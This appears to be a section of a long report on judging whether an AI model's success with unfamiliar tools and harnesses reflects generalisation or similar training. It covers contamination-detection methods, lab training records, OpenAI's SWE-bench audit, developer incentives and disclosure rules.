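A model that practised in one harness may do worse in another, but a lower score in the second is weak evidence that it practised in the first. A harness that lets a model do more or remember more would help even a model that had never practised with it. Harnesses of this kind greatly raised GPT-5.4's scores in rare programming languages and GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

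Testing two models in two harnesses deals with this problem. Suppose companies A and B each have a model and a harness, and the models get these illustrative scores on the same tasks.

| Model | A's harness | B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 80% | 65% |
| B's model | 70% | 75% |

Moving from B's harness to A's raises the score of A's model by 15 points and lowers that of B's model by 5, a difference of 20 points. If A's harness raised every model's score by the same amount, the difference would be zero.

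Even a large difference doesn't prove that the models practised in their own companies' harnesses. A company may have adjusted its harness to suit a finished model, for example by rewording tool descriptions until the model made fewer mistakes. Renaming tools to match the names a model itself proposed improved small models' scores without any training.

Equal performance across harnesses is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with rare programming languages when researchers moved them to another harness, so their success didn't depend on one harness. But developers can train a model in many harnesses. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, from October 2026, is about training open models by RL inside real harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. A model trained this way could do equally well in all of them even if it had practised a great deal.

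### Knowledge that the prompt did not supply

A model sometimes reveals what it was trained on by using a fact that its instructions didn't contain. When Gemini 3 Deep Think solved ARC puzzles written as numbers, it correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Randomly guessing two different colours from the ten used in the puzzles would get both right only once in 90 attempts, so Gemini had almost certainly learned the colour code in training.

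The model could have learned the colour code without practising the puzzles. Many of them have been public since 2019, along with software that displays them in colour, so the model could have picked up the code in pretraining.

A tester can check whether a model already knows a tool by leaving a detail out of the tool's description. Suppose a drawing program lifts the pen when it receives "Q7", and the description doesn't mention this. If the model needs a gap in a line and writes "Q7", it must have seen the command before. A command such as "UP" would be a poor choice because a model could easily guess it.

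If the program's manual is on the web, a model that produces the command "Q7" could have learned it in pretraining. If the program has never left one company's computers, the likely explanations are training on the program, a leak, or training on the outputs of another model that knew the command.

### Getting a model to repeat its training tasks

Researchers can prompt a model to write out its training material. Chat software puts special markers around each message to show who wrote it, and these markers usually appear only in training that comes after pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the marker that opens a user's message. The models then wrote a user's question, followed by an answer.

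Barbero and colleagues did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They used embeddings to find the closest match in meaning for each result among the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Many results were close to training examples. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same correct answer but different wrong options. The similarity in meaning was 0.99, while the similarity in spelling was only 0.70. They estimate that matching by spelling would have missed at least nine-tenths of the material they could extract.

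The method also worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by RL. The model repeated some of its training questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials. This is surprising because RL rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to write the questions. After RL, the probability of the model writing some training questions had risen from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. The rise is good evidence that RL contributed to the repetition, though it could partly reflect a greater tendency to write questions in that style.

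When a model repeats a task, you can't tell from that alone which stage of training the task came from. The researchers found that OLMo 2 was more likely to repeat a fine-tuning example if similar text had appeared in earlier stages. The task may even come from another company's training data, because a developer that trains on another model's outputs may pick up tasks that model was trained on. To test how useful extracted examples are for training, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on them. It performed about as well on most tests as a model trained on the originals, but scored 50% on instruction following, compared with 66% for the other model.

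For an open-weight model with secret training data, a tester could collect thousands of these invented requests and look for tool descriptions or drawing tasks. Repeated descriptions of the same unpublished pen program would be strong evidence of similar training. But without the training data, the tester couldn't check whether a single plausible request was a real training task or one the model made up. The method also doesn't directly apply to closed models, because the company's software adds the markers.

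### Testing whether a task was used in RL

Other methods start with a particular task and look for signs that the model was trained on it. The older ones check the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, since pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make the training text more probable. RL doesn't train the model to reproduce fixed text, but it often leaves the model with only a few ways of solving each task.

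Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for this narrowing with a method called Self-Critique. The model solves a problem, then reads its solution and tries to solve the problem in a different way. At each step of both solutions, the tester records the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next piece of text was:

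*H* = −Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible next piece *v*. If two pieces are equally likely, *H* is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.06. This gives one list of entropies for each solution, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, and the score is

cos(*E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub>) × (length of the shorter solution / length of the longer).

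A high score means that the model followed much the same path even when told to change it, which suggests that it was trained on the problem. The tester needs the text and the probabilities of possible next tokens, although the top three at each step are nearly enough.

Three other methods require different kinds of access:

- Min-kNN Distance, from Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, needs only the model's answers. The tester collects 32 answers to a problem and counts the edits needed to turn each one into its nearest neighbour, relative to their length. The average of the ten smallest distances is low if the model keeps writing similar solutions.
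- LaRA, from Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, needs the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The tester removes key information from a problem and measures how much the activations change compared with those for similar problems.
- DIBA, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, needs the model from before RL as well as the released one. The tester compares how often they solve a task and how probable each finds the same answers.

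The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training task than to a randomly chosen task the model was not trained on. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | two 7B models, average over four sets of problems | 0.70 and 0.64 |
| Self-Critique, retested by Zhang and colleagues | eight models | average 0.51 |
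| Min-kNN Distance | the same eight models | average 0.70 |
| Self-Critique, retested by Gwak and colleagues | LIMR, Eurus and Olmo | 0.44, 0.70 and 0.42 |
| LaRA | the same three models | 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 |
| DIBA | mathematics | about 0.8 |
| DIBA | tool use | about 0.70 |

None of these methods is accurate enough to settle a dispute about a single task, and some of the figures are imprecise. Two of Self-Critique's four sets have only 30 problems each, half of them used in training. An AUC of 0.72 on so few problems has a margin of error of about 0.18.

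Some of the comparisons are also unfair. For LaRA, and for four of the eight models in the Min-kNN tests, the training problems and the other problems came from different sources, so the methods may have partly detected a difference in difficulty or style. This probably explains only a little of Min-kNN's success, because it still averaged 0.68 on the other four models, where the researchers controlled the training and used the same kinds of puzzle for both groups.

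RL on similar problems can also make a model's answers to a problem more alike. Zhang and colleagues counted short fragments of reasoning that appeared in at least half of a model's answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200 of RL, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for training problems and from 840 to 3,476 for problems the model hadn't practised. Nearly identical answers are therefore better evidence of RL on that kind of problem than of RL on the exact one.

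Training a model on another model's solutions can leave this trace too. Min-kNN had an AUC of 0.76 on problems used in such training. A model's programs for drawing a bicycle may also be alike because there are few sensible ways to draw one. A tester should therefore compare how much these programs vary with how much the model's programs vary for an equally difficult picture in a newly invented language. If the bicycle programs were much more alike, that would be modest evidence of practice.

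DIBA's result on tool use is the most relevant to unfamiliar tools, but the method requires access that outsiders don't have to a closed model. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to work without the probabilities. Rewording the answers with another model also removed much of the trace, lowering the AUC for one mathematics model from 0.75 to 0.59. A company that shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning could unintentionally hide the trace in the same way.

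### Why a missing trace proves little

RL can improve a model's performance on its training tasks without affecting the signs that a test measures. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B by RL on 640 problems, including 64 from MATH-500, and held out another 64 for comparison. Before training, the model solved 14.1% of the first group and 13.2% of the second. Afterwards it solved 17.0% and 8.8%, so the gap widened from about 1 percentage point to 8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 16).

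A test based on the probability of the reference solutions did not detect the RL training. Its AUC was 0.49, about chance, both before and after RL. The same test did detect supervised fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.91 after two rounds of training on those solutions.

RL can also hide evidence that a model practised on test problems at an earlier stage. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model on ordinary material plus solutions to half the problems in six tests, and another on the ordinary material alone. The first model averaged 47.2% on the tests and the second 38.4%. Before RL, the best detection method had an AUC of 0.89. The researchers then trained both models by RL on clean problems. The detection methods grew less accurate as this training continued, but the first model still scored higher,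 at 45.6% to 40.5%. RL after fine-tuning is a normal way to build a model, so a developer could hide the evidence by accident.

The trace may also be faint because practice on some tasks improved the model's performance on others. DIBA relies on a difference between tasks that the model practised and tasks that it didn't, and Liu and colleagues found this difference harder to detect when such transfer occurred. If practice with a few pen programs made a model equally good at all of them, the practised ones would not stand out. DIBA also can't show whether training included a task that the model could already solve every time, because RL on such a task changes almost nothing.

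On tool use, DIBA identified about 23% of the training tasks when the tester set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of tasks the model hadn't trained on. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that a model practised a certain task. A flag from DIBA would raise that probability to about 96%, but the absence of a flag would lower it only to about 8%. For a closed model, the tester would have to use a weaker method, and finding no trace would usually change the probability even less.

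## What people inside a lab can see

Outsiders can't see a model's training records, so they look for traces of training. The developer's employees can search the list of training environments. If the drawing program is on it, the model has had narrow training, and nobody needs to measure how alike its answers are. The employees still need other records to find out whether that practice made any difference.

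### What each record can settle

A lab saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. It also has the training environments, logs and software.

| What the lab has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of environments | whether the model practised with the tool or a similar one | whether the practice helped |
| Logs of practice runs | what the model did with the tool and when it first succeeded | where it learned the skills it started with |
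| Scores at successive checkpoints | when the skill appeared | which of several changes at that time caused it |
| The model before RL | how much skill it already had | which earlier training supplied that skill |
| Held-out environments | how well it does with tools kept out of RL | how different those tools really are |
| Means to retrain without one ingredient | how much the ingredient contributed | whether a full-size run would give the same result |

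Few developers publish even a summary of their training environments. One exception is the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which lists the model's training tasks by type: 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks that use a code interpreter, and 4,417 tasks spread over 1,827 artificial environments.

An automated system built the artificial environments. For a category such as trip planning, it gathered data on hotels, restaurants and transport, then wrote functions for looking up that data. It wrote a simple task and a program to check the answer, then gradually made the task harder. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The published summary lists categories rather than individual environments, so an outsider can't rule out a drawing program among the 1,827, but a DeepSeek employee could check with a quick search.

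Logs help when the list is ambiguous. Suppose the list contains no drawing programs, but the logs show thousands of runs in which the model wrote code to plot charts, looked at the result and moved misplaced labels. Nobody at the lab would have called this a drawing task, but the practice could well help the model draw a bicycle.

### When the drawing tasks arrive

Checkpoints let a lab watch a skill develop. Suppose a lab tests its model on 200 requests in the unusual drawing program, which it keeps out of training. At step 300 of RL, it adds tasks from several other pen programs to the training. It also trains a copy of the model from that step on unrelated tasks instead. The scores below are invented.

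| Step of RL | With drawing tasks from step 300 | With unrelated tasks instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 200 | 27% | 27% |
| 300 | 29% | 29% |
| 400 | 51% | 31% |
| 500 | 60% | 33% |

The score rises by 31 points after the drawing tasks are added, but the copy trained without them also gains 4. The drawing tasks therefore account for about 27 points, which is far more than the random error on 200 requests and good evidence that family training produced most of the improvement. If both versions had reached 60%, the drawing tasks would have made no difference. The skill would have come from something earlier if the model had already scored 58% at step 300.

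The copy matters because labs often change several things at once. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab MiniMax, describes RL in stages, with changes between stages to the mix of subjects, the difficulty of the tasks and the maximum length of text. A drawing that needs sixty commands might improve only because the model can now write more. A jump in scores at the start of a stage would have at least three possible causes, and researchers couldn't tell them apart from a graph of scores alone.

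An outsider using Bayes' rule has to guess how likely a model is to succeed with and without similar training. In this example, the lab has measured both probabilities, at 0.60 with similar training and 0.33 without. But the experiment can't explain the model's 22% score before RL, which came from pretraining or demonstrations.

### DeepSeek's test with artificial tools

DeepSeek published a comparison of this kind. It took a version of V3.2 trained on demonstrations and gave it RL only on the artificial environments. It tested the model on three outside sets of tool tasks: τ²-bench, in which the model serves customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which use tools connected through MCP. Scores improved substantially on all three. DeepSeek also tested V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose RL had covered only code and search, and found no such improvement.

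*DeepSeek-V3.2* presents the gains as generalisation because the environments and tools in these tests did not appear in the model's RL. If DeepSeek's records are right, this rules out RL on the tests' own tools, but not family training. The artificial environments gave the model practice in calling purpose-built functions to meet a list of conditions, and the outside tests require much the same thing. One artificial environment was about travel, like the airline part of τ²-bench.

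The failure of the code and search training is more informative. Software work and web searches also require a model to plan, call tools and recover from errors, so if RL mainly taught those general habits, it should have helped at least a little on the outside tests. The result suggests that, for this model, similarity between the training and test tasks mattered a lot. However, V3.2-Exp was a separate model and may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean ablation.

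### MiniMax's trouble with new harnesses

MiniMax first assumed that a model would learn to handle unfamiliar tools if it practised with enough different ones. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes how the team started with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, then added more tools. Scores on public tests rose to respectable levels, but the model's performance fell sharply when the team moved it to a different harness.

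The team concluded that the general instructions, the user's request, the files and the tool's replies can all change, as well as the tool's description, so it generated training data that varied all of these. In internal tests with obscure harnesses, the resulting M2 model did better than the team had expected. MiniMax gave no figures for the fall or the recovery, but its account of the fall is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own model.

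MiniMax tested a later model, M2.5, on SWE-Bench Verified, the collection of bugs from Python projects, using two coding harnesses it called out-of-distribution. M2.5 scored 79.7% in Droid and 76.1% in OpenCode, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in both.

Those scores show that M2.5 could work in both harnesses, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on new tasks. MiniMax (2026) reports that training for the previous model, M2.1, drew on more than 10,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, which the company had turned into over 140,000 tasks. This series of models had therefore been trained extensively on fixing bugs in public projects. The harnesses may not have been very new either. MiniMax's RL software has handled hundreds of harnesses and thousands of formats for calling tools, so one more coding harness is a small change.

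DeepSeek found that changing the harness had little effect on V3.2, which scored between 72% and 74% on SWE-Bench Verified in several harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 46.4% in Claude Code with written reasoning and 39.3% in another harness without it. The harness seems to explain little of that gap, because the model scored only 37.1% in Claude Code without reasoning. An employee who had seen only the first two scores could easily have attributed the gap to the harness.

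### Office practice and software tests

A lab can hold out individual tasks or whole environments from training, and the choice affects how to interpret a success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends training and testing in different environments, ideally with different websites, kinds of task and levels of difficulty. Held-out tasks from a training environment share its tools and grader, so a model can do well on them by learning that environment's quirks.

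Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies labs with training data. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files, browsers and terminals. They first trained it on 3,000 demonstrations of those tasks generated by Kimi K2.6, another open model, and then used RL. None of the tasks involved software development.

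| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (varied tool tasks) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (function calls) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

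The largest gain was on the held-out tasks from the same collection, although that was only seven more tasks out of 40. The second-largest was on Toolathlon. Surge had modelled its collection on Toolathlon and reused some of Toolathlon's tools, so this gain looks like the result of similar training, though Mehta and colleagues say that no Toolathlon task or grader was used in training.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is more surprising, because it came from training on office work. The researchers compared the model's runs on 731 software tasks before and after that training. The share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 415.5 to 111.7. The reward never directly encouraged testing. The model may have learned to check its work in spreadsheets and carried that habit over to code.

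The model may also have copied the habit from Kimi's demonstrations, since the experiment did not separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of RL. The reward gave unsuccessful runs partial credit for using tools and finishing normally, so some of the improvement may have come from the model giving up less often. The researchers trained the model only once at this scale, and a second run might give different gains. Surge also benefits commercially from evidence that its kind of training data improves performance elsewhere.

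In DeepSeek's experiment, by contrast, practice with code and search did not help with other tools. The two results could both be right if varied practice carries over better than practice in one or two areas, since Surge's collection spanned 27 categories and V3.2-Exp's RL covered only two areas. The experiments also tested transfer in opposite directions, started from different models, and used different mixtures of demonstrations and RL.

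### How OpenAI found contamination

A developer can read model reasoning that its customers can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how this helped OpenAI discover that its own models knew parts of the benchmark. Each task has hidden tests that the model's solution must pass. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a setting called edit_only, which the instructions don't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

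GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. Its knowledge of Django could have come from public release notes rather than from training on the test. A person who knew Django well might have the same advantage. The successes are evidence of contamination in the broad sense, but not of deliberate practice.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote out details of the task and the exact change to the code. This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the material. It doesn't show how much their scores depended on that training, though OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

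The published evidence comes from what the models wrote when questioned, and outsiders could have done most of that questioning. It doesn't include a search of OpenAI's training data, which might have shown whether the solutions came from GitHub, a copy of the test or a purchased training set.

Engineers in the audit also reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them to have serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name that the instructions never gave. A model that has memorised the original solution can reproduce that name, and so can outscore a model that is better at programming.

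OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Within eight months, leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete work, and an experienced programmer could guess some unstated requirements. The model might have passed others because the original solutions were in its training data. OpenAI could check whether its models' passing answers to broken tasks match solutions in that data.

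### What a lab can't see in its own records

How much a lab can learn from a list of its training environments depends on how well the list describes them. Labs buy many of their environments from outside suppliers, and a supplier may have reused material from a public test. Surge disclosed that it had reused tools from Toolathlon in its collection. A lab that bought a similar collection from a supplier that didn't disclose this could unknowingly train on a test's tools, then report the score as evidence of generalisation.

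Demonstrations from other models create a similar problem. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes collecting office demonstrations from a changing set of strong models. MiniMax can read every demonstration, but it can't see what those models were trained on. If one of them had trained extensively on a drawing program, MiniMax's model could pick up some of that skill from its demonstrations, and MiniMax's records would name the other model but not include its training history.

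Pretraining data is too large for anyone to know everything in it. M2 trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which would take one person roughly 170,000 years to read without a break. A program can search the data much faster, but only for things that someone thinks to look for. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that it was very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that a model may fail just because the data happened to cover that case less well.

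Outside researchers who start from a finished open model know even less about its history. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes training small models to use tools. Its information that Qwen3-32B had already been trained with RL on artificial tool tasks comes from Qwen's own technical report. Without that report, an experimenter could easily have assumed that Qwen3-32B had no such training.

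Employees may see only their own team's work, so an employee who honestly denies that the lab trained its model to draw can be wrong. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams that keep producing new environments and adding them to the training mix. In Lambert's podcast episode *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI speculated that teams inside labs each follow their own measures, and that people there combine these measures partly by intuition.

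Labs also build environments with public tests in mind. Sutskever suspected that they did this unintentionally, but MiniMax did it openly. It took a usable part of GDPval, a public test of professional tasks, and generated a much larger collection around it to train its models in office work. It then reported that its M2.7 model scored 50.0 on GDPval-AA, a version of the same test. This was narrow training if any of the training tasks were also in the test, and family training even if none were, so the score is weak evidence of how M2.7 would handle an unfamiliar kind of office work.

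Even a complete and accurate list would leave the lab to decide what counts as similar. Researchers draw the line in very different places:

- *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), on checking whether a model's actions follow a policy, calls a scenario out-of-distribution if it belongs to a naming group that was absent from training. The same process built the scenarios on both sides of the line.
- *6GAgentGym* (2026), on managing mobile networks, describes using different network layouts for testing and replacing any test task whose wording overlapped too much with a training task. This removed 127 tasks, or 8.4% of the candidates.
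- DeepSeek counted a test as outside the training domain if its environments and tools had not appeared in RL.

*6GAgentGym* also reports a test in which a simple program guessed from a task's wording whether it came from training or testing. The program was right 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. That suggests the test was fair in that its tasks matched the training tasks, but it also means the test measured performance on very familiar-looking work. The same model could be labelled "out-of-distribution" by one of these standards but not by another.

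In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) sees the same difficulty throughout reinforcement learning. A paper that reports a better score on a standard test implies that the improvement will carry over to some other, usually unspecified, problem. Vinitsky argues that the field has no agreed way to infer this from the score, and a lab's records can't provide one either.

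### How far researchers think RL carries over

People who train models disagree about how far RL generalises. Sutskever said in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*, reported that a growing number of researchers doubted whether RL could produce human-level ability across many fields.

In September 2026, three researchers discussed the question in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked for the most likely technical reason that superintelligent AI might still not exist in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at everything people put into a test or an environment but do much worse elsewhere. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces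 some generalisation in practice.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave more weight to uneven abilities. In his experience, each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. The areas where a model is weak, or can't check its own work, limit what it can do overall. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, asked how far today's combination of model design and RL is from the best possible learner. All three were answering a question about what could go wrong, so their answers aren't forecasts.

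Two months later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could solve famous mathematical problems but couldn't edit Patel's videos. Patel still expected superintelligence by 2030, because he thought that models good at AI research would produce more general successors. Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to turn vague goals into environments and measures that a model can't exploit, and that this is most of the work.

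Patel suggested measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, and said that people still do this much faster. But GPT-6 Astra had already needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games. These observations could both be true if the skill works in small games with fixed rules but not yet in large ones, or if developers trained on grid games but not on much else that resembles a video game.

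People in these discussions disagree about how much RL carries over to work for which nobody has built an environment, though nobody claims that it carries over to everything or to nothing. DeepSeek's result with code and search supports the sceptics, while Surge's gains on software support the optimists, though most were small. A lab could provide better evidence by keeping an entire occupation out of its RL, such as all drawing and design work, and then measuring how much the model improved at it. The lab would then have to release a model that is probably worse at something customers will pay for, or pay for a second training run.

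### What developers gain from the claim

A model that can use any tool is worth more than one limited to a fixed list, because most companies have some software that no lab has copied. Developers therefore have a reason to describe a success as generalisation, and suppliers of environments have a reason to report broad gains. This incentive also affects which results they publish. For example, a lab might run ten tests on held-out tools and report only the three in which scores improved.

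The risk of being caught mostly deters labs from narrow training, such as training on the exact items of a famous test. A lab that did this would be embarrassed if its model recited the items or did much worse on a fresh version of the test. Family training carries much less risk, because outsiders struggle to detect it and customers often benefit from it. MiniMax describes it openly. A developer's denial is therefore most believable when it is specific. "We did not train on this test" is easier to disprove than "the model generalises well", and so riskier to say falsely.

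Admissions that hurt a company deserve more weight than claims that help it. OpenAI admitted that its own model had trained on material from a test OpenAI had published, but this did the company fairly little harm. It had stopped reporting scores on the test, the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the audit found the same problem in two competitors' models. DeepSeek's report that code and search practice did not help is also less damaging than it seems, because it makes the company's artificial environments look more valuable.

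### What outsiders get

Disclosure rules mostly treat training material as collections of data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary covers training after pretraining as well, and has headings for public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Training environments are programs, so they fit these headings badly, and a developer could probably complete the form without naming any.

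California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. A purchased set of tasks might fall under this rule. But if a developer disclosed only that it had licensed data for training in office work, readers would not know whether the model had practised with a particular spreadsheet program.

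In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index's questions about training data cover topics such as crawled, licensed and synthetic data, so a company could answer them well and still keep its list of training environments secret.

Government institutes and independent evaluators sometimes test a model before its release. They usually get access to the finished model, perhaps with fewer safeguards or with its reasoning visible, but not to the training records. They can run better tests than the public can, but they have the same difficulty telling whether success with an unfamiliar tool comes from generalisation or from similar training.

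Access to the model from before RL would help, because the most relevant detection method for tool use compares the model before and after RL. Evaluators could also ask questions that a lab can answer in confidence. For the drawing program, an evaluator could send the lab a successful run and ask it to search its environments, including those it bought, for similar commands and graders. The lab would report the closest matches and the model's score at the last checkpoint before it was trained on any of them.
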